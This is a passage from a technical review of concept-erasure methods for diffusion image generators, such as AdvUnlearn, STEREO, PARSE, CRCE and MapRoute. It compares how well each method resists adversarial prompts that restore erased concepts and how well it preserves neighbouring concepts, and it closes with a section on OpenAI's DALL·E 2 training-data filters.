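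Robustness is how well an erasure holds against this kind of search, while generality is how well it holds across the wordings that ordinary users choose. An erasure can have one without the other. Srivatsan also erased "church" together with its synonyms, and in the sample pictures churches disappeared for ordinary prompts but returned under CCE. AdvUnlearn, unlike MACE, trains against evasive prompts, yet in EraseBench it let through slightly more paraphrases of objects than MACE did.

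### How the erased region grows

Robust methods include the attack in training. They search for an embedding that still produces the target, train the model to stop producing the target from it, and usually search again. Each round widens the range of embeddings that the model must not turn into the target.

The cost to neighbors is easiest to calculate for methods that remove certain directions from the value vectors in cross-attention. If the erased directions $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are perpendicular to each other and have length one, a value vector $v$ becomes

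$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (e_i \cdot v)\, e_i .$$

A neighbor whose value vector $n$ has length one therefore loses the share $\sum_i (e_i \cdot n)^2$ of its squared length. No term in this sum is negative, so erasing another direction can increase the loss but never reduce it. Suppose "wolf" has a component of 0.3 along the first direction erased for "dog" and 0.4 along the second. It loses 9% of its squared length after the first round and 25% in total after the second. If the second direction had been perpendicular to "wolf", the second round would have added robustness and left the loss at 9%.

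Fine-tuning changes weights that neighboring concepts also use, though it follows no such exact rule. Developers therefore usually add a retention term, which penalizes changes in how the model responds to other prompts.

### What a retention term gives back

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, built AdvUnlearn on ESD's loss. At each of 1,000 training steps, the method finds an evasive prompt $c^*$ for the current model and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

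$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \tilde c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, \tilde c, t) \big\|^2 .$$

The first term is ESD's loss with $c^*$ in place of the target's name. The second term keeps the noise predictions close to those of the original model $\theta_0$ for prompts $\tilde c$ from a retain set of 243 prompts, such as "a photo of a" plus an object. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much this second term counts.

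Zhang and colleagues measured robustness with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that alters the text of the prompt. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, so lower is better. The generated pictures came from 10,000 ordinary captions. These are the results with nudity as the target:

| Method | Part of the model trained | Attack success | FID |
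|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | image-forming network | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD against evasive prompts, no retention term | image-forming network | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | image-forming network | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

On the image-forming network, training against evasive prompts lowered attack success by 30 points but raised FID by 8.3. Adding the retention term lowered FID by 6.6 but raised attack success by 21 points, undoing most of the hardening. Moving the training to the text encoder lowered both attack success and FID. *TEA* (August 2026) also trains only the text encoder, but it still describes efficient, scalable and robust suppression as an open challenge.

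Zhang and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ alone, which shows the trade-off directly. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased attack success from 13% to 37%. It also raised a CLIP-based score for how well pictures match their captions from 0.282 to 0.300, compared with 0.311 for the unedited model.

The choice of prompts in the retain set mattered almost as much. A language model removed prompts related to the target, which for nudity included those mentioning attractive clothing or particular body parts. This lowered attack success from 38% to 21% and raised FID by only half a point. Some of the removed prompts may well have produced nudity. But the filter also removes protection from the harmless concepts closest to the target, and FID on ordinary captions can hardly detect damage to those concepts.

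The results for styles show that FID can miss large losses in similar styles. In erasing Van Gogh's style, AdvUnlearn reduced attack success to 2%, compared with 36% for ESD, and its FID of 17.0 was close to the unedited model's 16.7. But when Amara and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to erase artists in EraseBench, recognition of similar artists fell from 69% to 27%.

Attack success also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Zhang and colleagues report that CCE succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 24% of cases when the target was "tench", a fish. Srivatsan reports 91% for the same method, target and attack.

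### Searching first and erasing once

STEREO separates the search from the final erasure. Its first stage alternates between erasing the target and finding embeddings that bring it back. It then discards the edited model, keeps the embeddings $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and erases the target from the original model in a single run. Leaving out a rescaling of the terms, the edited model learns to predict

$$\epsilon(x_t) + s\,[\epsilon(x_t, a) - \epsilon(x_t)] - \frac{s}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} [\epsilon(x_t, p_i) - \epsilon(x_t)],$$

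where all predictions come from the original model, $s$ is the strength and $a$ is an anchor prompt that contains the target in some setting. With "parachute in the sky" as the anchor, subtracting the parachute leaves the sky. Srivatsan had GPT-4 write 200 anchors for each target.

The results for nudity show what each stage contributes:

| Version | Suggestive prompts | Ring-A-Bell attack | CCE attack | FID |
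|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 74.7% | 90.5% | 94.7% | 14.1 |
| first stage, first round | 30.5% | 71.6% | 89.5% | 13.4 |
| first stage, last round | 0% | 0% | 54.7% | 50.3 |
| ESD's loss with the embeddings found | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 38.1 |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 15.1 |

Repeated searching and erasing ruined the pictures, and CCE still succeeded more than half the time. The second stage improved both robustness and FID, so much of the earlier damage came from stacking edits on top of each other. Using two embeddings in that stage instead of none lowered CCE's success rate from 46% to 4% but raised FID from 11.6 to 15.7. The FID of 11.6 is lower than the unedited model's, but FID measures resemblance to photographs and does not directly measure how much an edit has changed. Srivatsan gives two FID values for the finished model, 15.1 and 15.7, so differences of half a point mean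 little.

STEREO's anchors protect the settings in which the target appears, but they don't have to mention neighboring concepts. An anchor for "dog" can therefore preserve a park without preserving wolves. Srivatsan tested other concepts only with FID, caption scores and sample pictures of things far from the target, such as a cassette player after erasing "tench". Those measures could not have revealed a loss like the one Wang and colleagues found among dog breeds, apparently in a test without anchors.

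### Retention without a list of concepts

A retain set best protects what it contains, but a few hundred prompts cannot represent everything a generator can draw. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to achieve robustness without any retention data.

To find out why erasing one word leaves so much of a concept behind, the AEGIS paper compared the model's noise predictions for "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, and those for the other three were further away. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for "naked" also moved, but those for the other three hardly changed. AEGIS therefore steers the model away from an optimized embedding near the center of the whole group instead of from a single word. Making only this change to ESD lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76% to 26%.

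One of the chosen words, "impure," can also describe water or gold, so an erasure that affects it extends beyond nudity. Erasing a target at the center of a loosely defined group generalizes better to synonyms but also does more damage to the group's other concepts.

To limit the damage, AEGIS penalizes the distance between the edited weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r = \theta - \theta_0$ the gradient of the penalty. When the two conflict, meaning $g_e \cdot g_r < 0$, the update uses

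$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\, \frac{g_e \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1 .$$

With $\omega = 1$, $\hat g$ is perpendicular to $g_r$, so a small step no longer takes the weights further from their original values. Training starts with a small $\omega$ so that erasing comes first, and the penalty has no effect when there is no conflict. Much like TIME's, the penalty depends only on the size of a weight change, regardless of whether the change would harm a neighbor.

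Li and colleagues give a theorem that this correction benefits retention, but it does not cover conflicting gradients, which is the case that matters. The theorem assumes $\ell < L$ for two curvature constants and also requires $\ell \ge L\,\|g_e - g_r\|^2 / \|g_e + g_r\|^2$. When the gradients conflict, the ratio on the right is greater than 1, so the two conditions cannot both hold. Support for the method therefore rests on experiments.

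In those experiments, with nudity as the target, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 8.5% of cases against AEGIS, compared with 14.1% against STEREO and 73.2% against ESD. AEGIS also had the best FID of the three, at 17.4. Li and colleagues tested only the weaker version of AdvUnlearn, which trains the image-forming network, but AEGIS's figures are also better than those Zhang and colleagues report for the stronger version. Preservation was again measured only by FID and caption scores, so the effect on concepts close to the erased one is unknown.

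### Growing an erasure around other concepts

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* addresses the shared directions directly. Before anyone names a target, its method, PARSE, records how each entry in the text encoder's vocabulary steers denoising and stores pictures generated from that entry. Given a target, PARSE ranks the entries by how closely their effect on denoising matches the target's. It puts the top entries on the erase list if CLIP consistently finds the target in their stored pictures, and puts all other entries on the retain list. When the target is "apple", PARSE retains "fruit" because many pictures of fruit contain no apples.

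PARSE removes from the erased directions any component they share with the retained ones. In the wolf example, this would make both components zero, and wolves would lose nothing however many directions the method added. PARSE then searches, for at most five rounds, for embeddings that still produce the target. It scales each embedding's value vector to length one and subtracts the part that lies in the retained or already erased directions. It adds the remainder to the erased directions only if its length exceeds 0.6, so it adds nothing for an embedding whose value vector has more than 64% of its squared length in those directions. This threshold sets the trade-off between robustness and preservation.

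The protection cannot be exact for the entire retain list, which averages about 40,000 concepts, but it can be exact for a much smaller set of directions. Value vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 come from text embeddings with 768 dimensions, so the vectors for 40,000 concepts would almost certainly span all the available directions and leave none to erase.

PARSE's results are nevertheless the best in its own comparison. With "garbage truck" as the target, CCE succeeded in 8.6% of cases against PARSE, 9.8% against STEREO and 91.3% against AdvUnlearn. PARSE's FID was 14.4, close to the unedited model's 14.2, while STEREO's was 16.4. For nudity, PARSE's search for further embeddings lowered CCE's success rate from 24% to 3.4% without raising FID.

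The evidence on neighboring concepts is weaker. In sample pictures, the model could still draw a tow truck after garbage trucks were erased, while models edited with several other methods could not. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* also reports better scores on retained concepts for five targets. But those scores are averages over 40,000 concepts, almost all unrelated to the target, and PARSE's protected list included the same concepts.

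The paper also introduces a combined score, BEUS, to rank methods on both aims at once. With $A$ for the attack success in percent, it is the harmonic mean of

$$1 - \frac{A}{100} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1 + \log(1 + \text{FID})} .$$

Because of the logarithm, bad pictures lower the score very little. Zhang and colleagues found that EDiff, when used to erase nudity, produced similar pictures whatever the prompt, with an FID of 233 and an attack success of 2.1%. With natural logarithms, this useless model gets a BEUS of 0.27, while ESD gets 0.26 with an FID of 18.2 and an attack success of 73.2%. An edit that blocked every attack and kept the unedited model's FID would score 0.42. Because BEUS measures preservation by FID, a method could also destroy every neighbor of its target with little effect on the score.

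### Peers that training never saw

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) tests preservation more strictly. When the target is a celebrity or an artist's style, it measures the effect on 50 other celebrities or styles that the method had no access to during training.

The method itself, PPAA, limits how far an erasure may go. Let $p_e$ be the target's embedding, $p_g$ that of a general substitute such as "person", and $W_0$ and $W$ the original and edited cross-attention matrices. Two of its loss terms are

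$$\max\big(\text{sim}(Wp_e, W_0p_e) - m_{\text{push}},\, 0\big), \qquad \max\!\left(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\text{sim}(Wp_e, W_0p_g)}{\text{sim}(W_0p_e, W_0p_g)},\, 0\right),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. The first pushes the target away from its old representation and stops once the similarity has fallen to $m_{\text{push}}$. The second requires the target to keep a set share of its original similarity to the substitute, 40% in the experiments. Erasing Barack Obama should thus leave intact what the model knows about people in general, which it also needs for Will Smith. Two further terms keep the substitute's representation and the model's basic denoising steady.

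Varying $m_{\text{push}}$ gives a curve of erasure against preservation. For celebrities and styles, PPAA's curve is better than those of all the other methods tested, including STEREO and DUO. DUO is a fine-tuning method that trains the model to denoise pictures of the target badly. This is good evidence that a bounded edit spares neighbors better than existing robust methods. However, the erasure scores on these curves come from prompts that name the target, so they don't measure robustness.

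A separate experiment tested the attacks, with nudity as the target concept. It again measured preservation on ordinary captions, using CMMD, which here compares the edited model's images with the original model's images for the same captions. Lower scores mean better preservation.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds | CCE succeeds | CMMD, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.9 |
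| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.1 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.4 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.5 |
| PPAA | 83% | 20% | 1.4 |

STEREO resisted both attacks but, by this measure, changed the pictures about a hundred times as much as PPAA did. PPAA barely resisted UnlearnDiffAtk, and its developers acknowledge that it includes no training against attacks. They suggest combining it with STEREO's search stage but do not report testing the combination.

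Srivatsan's own FID for STEREO had suggested only slight damage on the same kind of captions. The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference. If a model's pictures change considerably but stay about as close to real photographs, FID stays level while CMMD rises. CMMD also counts harmless changes, so a high value alone does not show that the pictures got worse.

### A new frontier or another point on the old one

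Developers often speak of a frontier, the curve of the best robustness available at each level of preservation. Raising AdvUnlearn's $\gamma$ or PPAA's $m_{\text{push}}$ moves that method along its own curve. A new method shifts the frontier only if it improves robustness or preservation without worsening the other.

Newer methods have improved the tradeoff between robustness to nudity attacks and image quality on ordinary captions. AdvUnlearn and STEREO are more robust than ESD, but their FID is about one point higher. In their developers' comparisons, AEGIS and PARSE beat ESD on both robustness and FID, and they match or beat STEREO on every reported nudity attack with a better FID. PPAA beats ESD and UCE on both measures but is less robust than DUO and STEREO, so it offers a different tradeoff from those two.

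The developers of the winning methods ran these comparisons, and rankings sometimes change when another group runs the tests. For example, *SuMa* (2025) presents a method that replaces a target with something similar, such as a garbage truck with a semi-trailer truck, and reports that attacks succeed against it about as often as against STEREO. But when PPAA's developers tested *SuMa*'s method on nudity, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded in 83% of cases, ten times as often as against STEREO.

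None of these studies reports both attack success and a separate score for close neighbors on the same edited model, so it is still unknown whether the frontier has moved for neighbors. PARSE comes closest with its retained concepts, and PPAA has both kinds of test but on different targets. An experiment that attacked the celebrity erasures and scored the 50 peers on the same models would answer the question for faces. For objects, researchers would also have to decide which neighbors an erasure should spare. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), which chooses replacement concepts automatically with CLIP's text encoder, lists the unclear boundary of those replacements as a limitation.

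### The training filters of DALL·E 2

OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2022, before it trained its image generator DALL·E 2. It used classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures and keep them out of the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company set the thresholds to remove all the bad data, even if much good data went with it, because teaching a model new things later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

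To check the effect, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced images of almost only men. Images of men were also more common from the unfiltered version, but by a smaller margin. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the training captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that this was because the data showed women in sexualized contexts more often and because the classifiers were also biased.

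It responded by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A further classifier estimated how likely each picture was to come from the unfiltered data, and the weight was

$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})} .$$

A picture with a probability of 0.8 thus counted four times. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" differed from those in the unfiltered data by only about 1%. A filtered model trained further with these weights behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts. However, reweighting did not bring back the harmless pictures that the filters had removed.

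According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures for the next version and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against depicting women. OpenAI also placed safeguards around the finished model, including classifiers that check each picture before the user sees it.

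## Methods that state where the concept ends

Most erasure methods start from little more than the target's name. The word "dog" doesn't settle whether labradors should disappear too, or whether a husky-like wolf should stay. If much of the conflict between generality and specificity comes from this missing information, a method should do better with explicit lists of what to erase and what to keep. Several groups have tried this, but they draw the boundary in different places.

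### The same word on opposite lists

TIME's test and CRCE both treat puppies and chihuahuas as part of "dog", whereas Wang and colleagues protect puppies and labradors. For "horse", they protect seven neighbors, and CRCE's lists split these almost evenly:

| Target | Word | Should change with the target | Should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | puppy | TIME, CRCE, EraseBench | Wang and colleagues |
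| dog | beagle | EraseBench | Wang and colleagues |
| horse | mare, stallion, pony | CRCE | Wang and colleagues |
| horse | donkey, mule, zebra | – | CRCE, Wang and colleagues |

The seventh neighbor, "foal", is on neither of CRCE's lists, although "colt" and "filly" are on the list to erase.

These choices can reverse a ranking. When the target was "dog", all the neighbors were breeds or puppies. The last two columns below are harmonic means that combine the removal of named dogs with the result for those neighbors. In the first of these columns, keeping breeds and puppies counts as success, and in the second, erasing them does.

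| Method | Named dogs removed | Original accuracy kept on breeds and puppies | Score if they should stay | Score if they should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75% | 93.5% | 83% | 12% |
| STEREO | 100% | 1.8% | 4% | 99% |

The pictures are the same in both cases. ESD is much the better method under one boundary and much the worse under the other.

Redrawing the concept's boundary resolves only part of the conflict, because STEREO also damaged concepts that are not subtypes of the erased one. The disagreement over labels could explain all the damage to dog breeds and some of the damage around "horse", but none of the damage around "castle".

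### Two lists from a language model

CRCE prompts a language model, ChatGPT-o1, for 15 coreferences to erase with the target and 15 similar but distinct concepts to retain. The prompt specifies phrases that an image generator can draw and that don't bring in someone else. For example, "Frequent co-star with Bruce Willis" would be a bad coreference for the actor Samuel L. Jackson because the generator might draw Willis. An ambiguous word such as "apple" gets separate lists for the fruit and the company.

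The language model also rates its certainty about each entry on a five-step scale, which CRCE turns into weights from 1.0 down to 0.2. Training then extends ESD's loss with a term for each list:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(c') - a\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} w_r\,\|\epsilon_\theta(r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\|^2 .$$

Here $a$ is the prediction that ESD trains the model to make for "dog". The second term trains the model to make the same prediction for coreferences $c'$, such as "puppy", and the third keeps its predictions for retained concepts $r$, such as "wolf", at their original values. Each training step draws $M$ coreferences and $N$ retained concepts at random.

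Xue and colleagues collected such lists for 50 targets in a dataset called CorefConcept, which covers 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. Ten entries from each list are used for training, and the other five are held out for testing. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, gives a yes or no answer on whether each picture shows the concept. The table gives the percentage of yes answers for objects, using only held-out words for the last two lists. The final column is the three-part harmonic mean that Lu and colleagues used, calculated here from the other columns.

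| Method | Target | Coreferences | Retained concepts | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 83.3 | 91.6 | 80.6 | – |
| UCE | 1.3 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| Receler | 2.4 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.3 | 39.9 | 69.9 | 72.6 |
| MACE | 2.1 | 9.1 | 68.8 | 83.9 |
| CRCE | 1.3 | 26.3 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

CRCE beats ESD, the method it extends, on both lists. It draws the retained concepts almost as well as the unedited model does, and it lets through a third fewer coreferences than ESD. MACE lets through about a third as many coreferences as CRCE and has a slightly higher harmonic mean, although Xue and colleagues describe CRCE as the most balanced method. CRCE is the better choice for someone who cares more about the retained concepts.

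Another comparison isolates the value of the lists. RealEra, an earlier method, draws its extra training concepts at random from a sphere around the target in CLIP's embedding space. When Xue and colleagues kept CRCE's loss but chose concepts RealEra's way, 62.4% of coreferences survived, compared with 26.3% with the lists. Retained concepts scored 84.8% with the sphere and 79.6% with the lists. The lists therefore greatly improved generality but modestly reduced specificity. That fits the overlap between synonyms and neighbors in CLIP's space. But the language model wrote both the training and test words, so the test favors the boundaries it set for concepts such as "dog".

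### Why UCE looks so bad here

UCE's 14.6% on retained concepts is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect specificity in Lu and colleagues' test. CorefConcept's neighbors are closer to the target than ships are to frogs, which must explain part of the gap. It probably does not explain most of it, because Wang and colleagues chose neighbors that are at least as close, and UCE kept an average of 88.6% of the original accuracy on them.

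The settings may matter more. Xue and colleagues used UCE's default settings for every target, and Bui and colleagues had already shown that UCE can ruin a model in some set-ups. When the targets were characters and celebrities, UCE's scores on retained concepts fell to 1% and 5%, which looks more like general than selective damage. Receler, which Xue and colleagues also ran with default settings, shows a similar discrepancy, scoring 8.7% here but 65.4% on similar objects in EraseBench.

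The evaluations also use different judges. CLIP picks the best match from a fixed list of labels, so a distorted sheep can still count as a sheep if no other label fits better. A yes-or-no question doesn't compare labels, so the same image can fail.

CorefConcept has no unrelated controls because Xue and colleagues consider them too easy, but here they would have shown whether UCE had damaged only the neighbors or the whole model.

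### Which parts of the lists matter

The entries vary in quality. Four of the five held-out coreferences for "horse" contain the word "horse", such as "wild horse" and "Arabian horse", so they hardly test whether the erasure extends to other wordings. The held-out concepts to retain include giraffe and hippopotamus, while mule and zebra, which are closer to horse, are in the training half. The coreferences for Tom Cruise include "box-office megastar" and "Scientology adherent", which fit many other people. The unedited model produced the right face for only 17.9% of held-out celebrity coreferences, so CRCE's rate of 1.3% is weak evidence of erasure.

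Xue and colleagues tested the certainty weights by setting some or all of them to 1. These are the results for objects on held-out words:

| Language model's weights used for | Coreferences still drawn | Retained concepts still drawn |
|---|---|---|
| neither list | 36.0% | 79.8% |
| coreferences only | 34.4% | 82.3% |
| retained concepts only | 27.5% | 76.6% |
| both lists | 26.3% | 79.6% |

They conclude that accurate weights matter most for the coreferences. In these figures, though, most of the gain in generality comes from weighting the retained concepts. No weight exceeds 1, so weighting the retained concepts weakens the term that protects them and allows more erasing. Some of the gain may therefore come from this shift in balance and have little to do with the language model's judgment.

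They also varied how many words each training step draws from the two lists, while the lists themselves stayed the same length. The table shows the percentage of held-out coreferences that survived:

| Coreferences per step | 1 retained | 3 retained | 5 retained | 10 retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| 3 | 37.2 | 48.3 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
| 5 | 37.9 | 26.3 | 55.2 | 31.4 |
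| 10 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 33.3 | 54.2 |

The four worst results are exactly those with equal numbers of coreferences and retained concepts. Nothing in the loss gives equal numbers a special role, so the pattern may come from a fault in the code or the set-up, and it is not good evidence about how long a list should be. Xue and colleagues suggest that too many words give the model conflicting signals, citing the 54.2% for ten words of each kind. But one word of each kind did even worse, and ten coreferences with five retained concepts did fairly well.

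The headline result for CRCE, 26.3% of coreferences left, is the best of these 16 settings, and it was selected on the same held-out words that the main comparison uses. The other settings with unequal numbers left 31% to 38% of coreferences, so the headline result probably overstates how well the method works.

Varying the training words helps more clearly. Training on one fixed selection left 32.2% of coreferences and preserved 72.4% of retained concepts, both worse results than drawing new words at each step.

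### Siblings as the replacement and the fence

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the concept that replaces the target as part of the boundary. It looks for siblings, which belong to the same category as the target but lack its defining attributes. If the target is cats, dogs and raccoons are siblings, but kittens overlap with the target and chairs are too unrelated.

SELECT runs before an existing erasure method and supplies it with a replacement and a list of concepts to keep. A language model first proposes siblings. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, then estimates how strongly each candidate $a$ evokes words associated with the target $t$:

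$$U(a,t) = \frac{\text{average probability of the target's associated words, given } a}{\text{average probability of the same words, given } t} .$$

SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest values, because a replacement that evokes the same surroundings as the target may bring the target back. It then puts each remaining candidate into ordinary prompts about the target and uses a language model to measure how natural the result is. The most natural candidate becomes the replacement, and the next best go on the list of concepts to keep. For "cat", the replacement is "dog" and the list consists of raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf. For "corgi", the replacement is "dachshund" and the list contains other breeds, including beagle and poodle.

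Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of replacement on its own by erasing ten targets with the same method and settings and changing only the replacement. The scores measure the average relative drop in the model's response to the target and to its neighbors, not the share of pictures that changed.

| Type of replacement | Examples for "cat" | Fall for the target | Fall for close neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
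| overlaps with the target | kitten, house cat | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| looks similar | tiger, lynx | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| general or empty | animal, empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| sibling | raccoon, rabbit | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| unrelated | chair, airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% |

Sibling replacements suppressed the target more than general replacements did and harmed its neighbors slightly less. Unrelated replacements suppressed the target about 1.6 times as much as siblings did, but harmed its neighbors twice as much. These results support the earlier finding by Bui and colleagues that close relatives make good replacements.

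A single replacement is unlikely to suit every target. Zhang and colleagues moved one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original and recorded how much of the target each layer removed. The effect was as concentrated as if about four of the 16 layers had contributed equally for celebrities, and about ten for objects. Targets with a more dispersed effect tended to survive more often when the replacement was poorly chosen. The effect was more dispersed for "dog" than for "corgi". The correlations were moderate, at about 0.4 for objects, so dispersion explains at most part of why some targets survive.

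In the main object test, Zhang and colleagues combined SELECT with SPEED, the closed-form method from the celebrity comparisons. These are averages over nine targets, in percent of pictures recognized:

| Replacement | Target | Synonyms | Close neighbors | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty prompt | 45.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| "ground" | 35.6 | 44.1 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| chosen by SELECT | 0.5 | 7.6 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

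Erasure became far more complete without extra damage to neighboring concepts. The gain looks large partly because the baselines were weak: SPEED with "ground" as the replacement left 92% of cats recognizable. The synonyms were also easy ones. For "dog" they were "domestic dog", "canine" and "pet dog", so the test doesn't show whether labradors and puppies were also erased, or whether they should have been.

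The advantage was smaller when Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once. With MACE as the underlying method, SELECT lowered recognition of erased faces from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of retained faces also fell, from 79.0% to 76.9%, so someone who cares equally about both would prefer the general replacement, "a person". With SPEED, SELECT lowered recognition of erased faces from 24.2% to 12.7%, while recognition of retained faces fell by less than a percentage point.

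Zhang and colleagues could not use SELECT's own keep lists in these larger erasures, because the siblings of one target were often other targets. When both Brad Pitt and George Clooney are being erased, for example, neither can be kept to mark the other's boundary. The researchers instead used the same predefined list of 100 retained celebrities for every method, and they describe the lack of coordination between boundaries as a limitation.

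*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) organizes the concepts to be erased into supertypes and subtypes. It uses shared categories to group concepts for removal, whereas SELECT uses them to find concepts to spare.

Nudity has no obvious sibling concept, so SELECT replaces "nudity, sexual" with descriptions such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". When SPEED erased nudity using these descriptions, a detector found 15 exposed body parts in the pictures from a set of risky prompts, compared with 75 when the replacement was "a person wearing clothes". But the more specific descriptions also moved the model's other pictures further from real photographs, raising the FID on ordinary captions from 25.8 to 31.6.

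### A module for each target

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MapRoute*, leave the generator's weights alone and insert small modules after the text encoder. Each module should turn the embedding of one target into that of a replacement and return every other embedding unchanged. Training first teaches it to return its input. It then minimizes

$$\|m(E(t)) - E(s)\|^2 + \|m(E(c)) - E(c)\|^2 + \|m(E(n)) - E(n)\|^2 ,$$

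where $m$ is the module, $E$ the text encoder, $t$ a target expression and $s$ the replacement. The concepts $c$ come from a dictionary of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases, and the names $n$ from a list of 8,578 people.

The module has three layers, each with a nonlinear step, so unlike a closed-form edit, it can treat two similar embeddings very differently. This brings MapRoute closer to the idealized edit that is not subject to the proposed lower bound on collateral loss.

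The sharp boundary requires both enough layers and enough examples. In the object test, recognition of the other classes fell from 99.5% with the full module to 16.3% with two layers instead of three, and to 19.5% without the dictionary.

On CIFAR-10, MapRoute left 0.5% of targets and 0.9% of synonyms recognizable, compared with 8.5% and 10.5% for MACE. In another test, Li and colleagues erased dogs, trucks, deer and Van Gogh, using prompts that combined objects with artists' styles. Neither method left any erased objects recognizable, but other objects were recognized 98.4% of the time with MapRoute, 83.5% with MACE and 90.7% with the unedited model. Removing Van Gogh's brushwork may have made these objects easier to recognize, since the edit is very unlikely to have improved the generator's ability to draw them.

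The scores depend on a broad definition of each target. For every CIFAR-10 class, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 supply ten narrower concepts and erased them together. The "airplane" example in *MapRoute*'s published code includes "plane", "jet" and "aircraft", but also "helicopter", "drone", "spacecraft" and "flying". The first three are obvious synonyms, so the test of generality probably included words that the module had learned to erase. Losing the ability to generate helicopters would not lower the specificity score, even though a helicopter is not an airplane, because none of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes is a helicopter.

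The dictionary can also conflict with the erase list. "Kitten" is erased along with "cat", but a dictionary of common words may well contain it. Unless someone removes it from the dictionary, one part of the loss pulls "kitten" towards the replacement while another holds it in place. For expressions on neither list, such as "a pet that barks and wags its tail", the result depends on how the module generalizes.

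### Deciding when to intervene

Erasing many concepts requires many modules. MapRoute compares the prompt's embedding with those of all the targets and applies the $k$ most similar modules one after another, however low their similarity. The code's example has modules for cats, trucks, the painter Brett Whiteley and Van Gogh, with $k = 2$ and the prompt "A photo of a cat". The cat module runs, but so does one of the others, whose target the prompt doesn't mention. MapRoute therefore relies on each module to leave concepts other than its target unchanged. With the same $k$, a prompt that names three targets would pass through only two modules.

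A threshold would avoid running unneeded modules, but it would bring back the trade-off between generality and specificity. In the CLIP distances for "dog", any threshold loose enough to include "guide dog" also includes "cat", so one strict enough to exclude "cat" would fail to block guide dogs.

A better signal could reduce the overlap. *DSS* (2026) reports that gates based on text embeddings react to sensitive words even when the resulting picture is harmless. It instead uses activations from the middle of the image-forming network, which reflect more of what the model is about to draw. The evidence includes prompts whose wording doesn't match the resulting picture, such as alarming text that produces a safe image. But the gate still needs a threshold, and even with a perfect dog detector, someone would have to decide whether a dingo counts as a dog.

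*GrOCE* (2025) states that an edited model should ideally draw exactly what the original would if the prompt's meaning does not contain the target, and otherwise remove only the target. The method represents concepts as points in a graph, links those with related meanings, and searches for the smallest set of points whose removal cuts every path to the target but leaves the other concepts connected. The graph makes the concept's boundary explicit, but that boundary depends on which links the graph contains.

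### Where the lists run out

The strongest evidence for explicit boundaries comes from comparisons that keep most of the method fixed. CRCE improved on ESD in both generality and specificity. Replacing a concept with a sibling suppressed it better and damaged neighboring concepts less than replacing it with a general concept. Some of the conflict between generality and specificity in simpler methods therefore comes from poor instructions, and better instructions can remove that part without a new generator.

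A method that relies on a list works best on the terms in that list. CRCE reduced the recognition rate for coreferences used in training to about 15% of its original value, but only to 29% for held-out coreferences. A longer list would help with obvious omissions, but no list can include every way a user might describe a dog.

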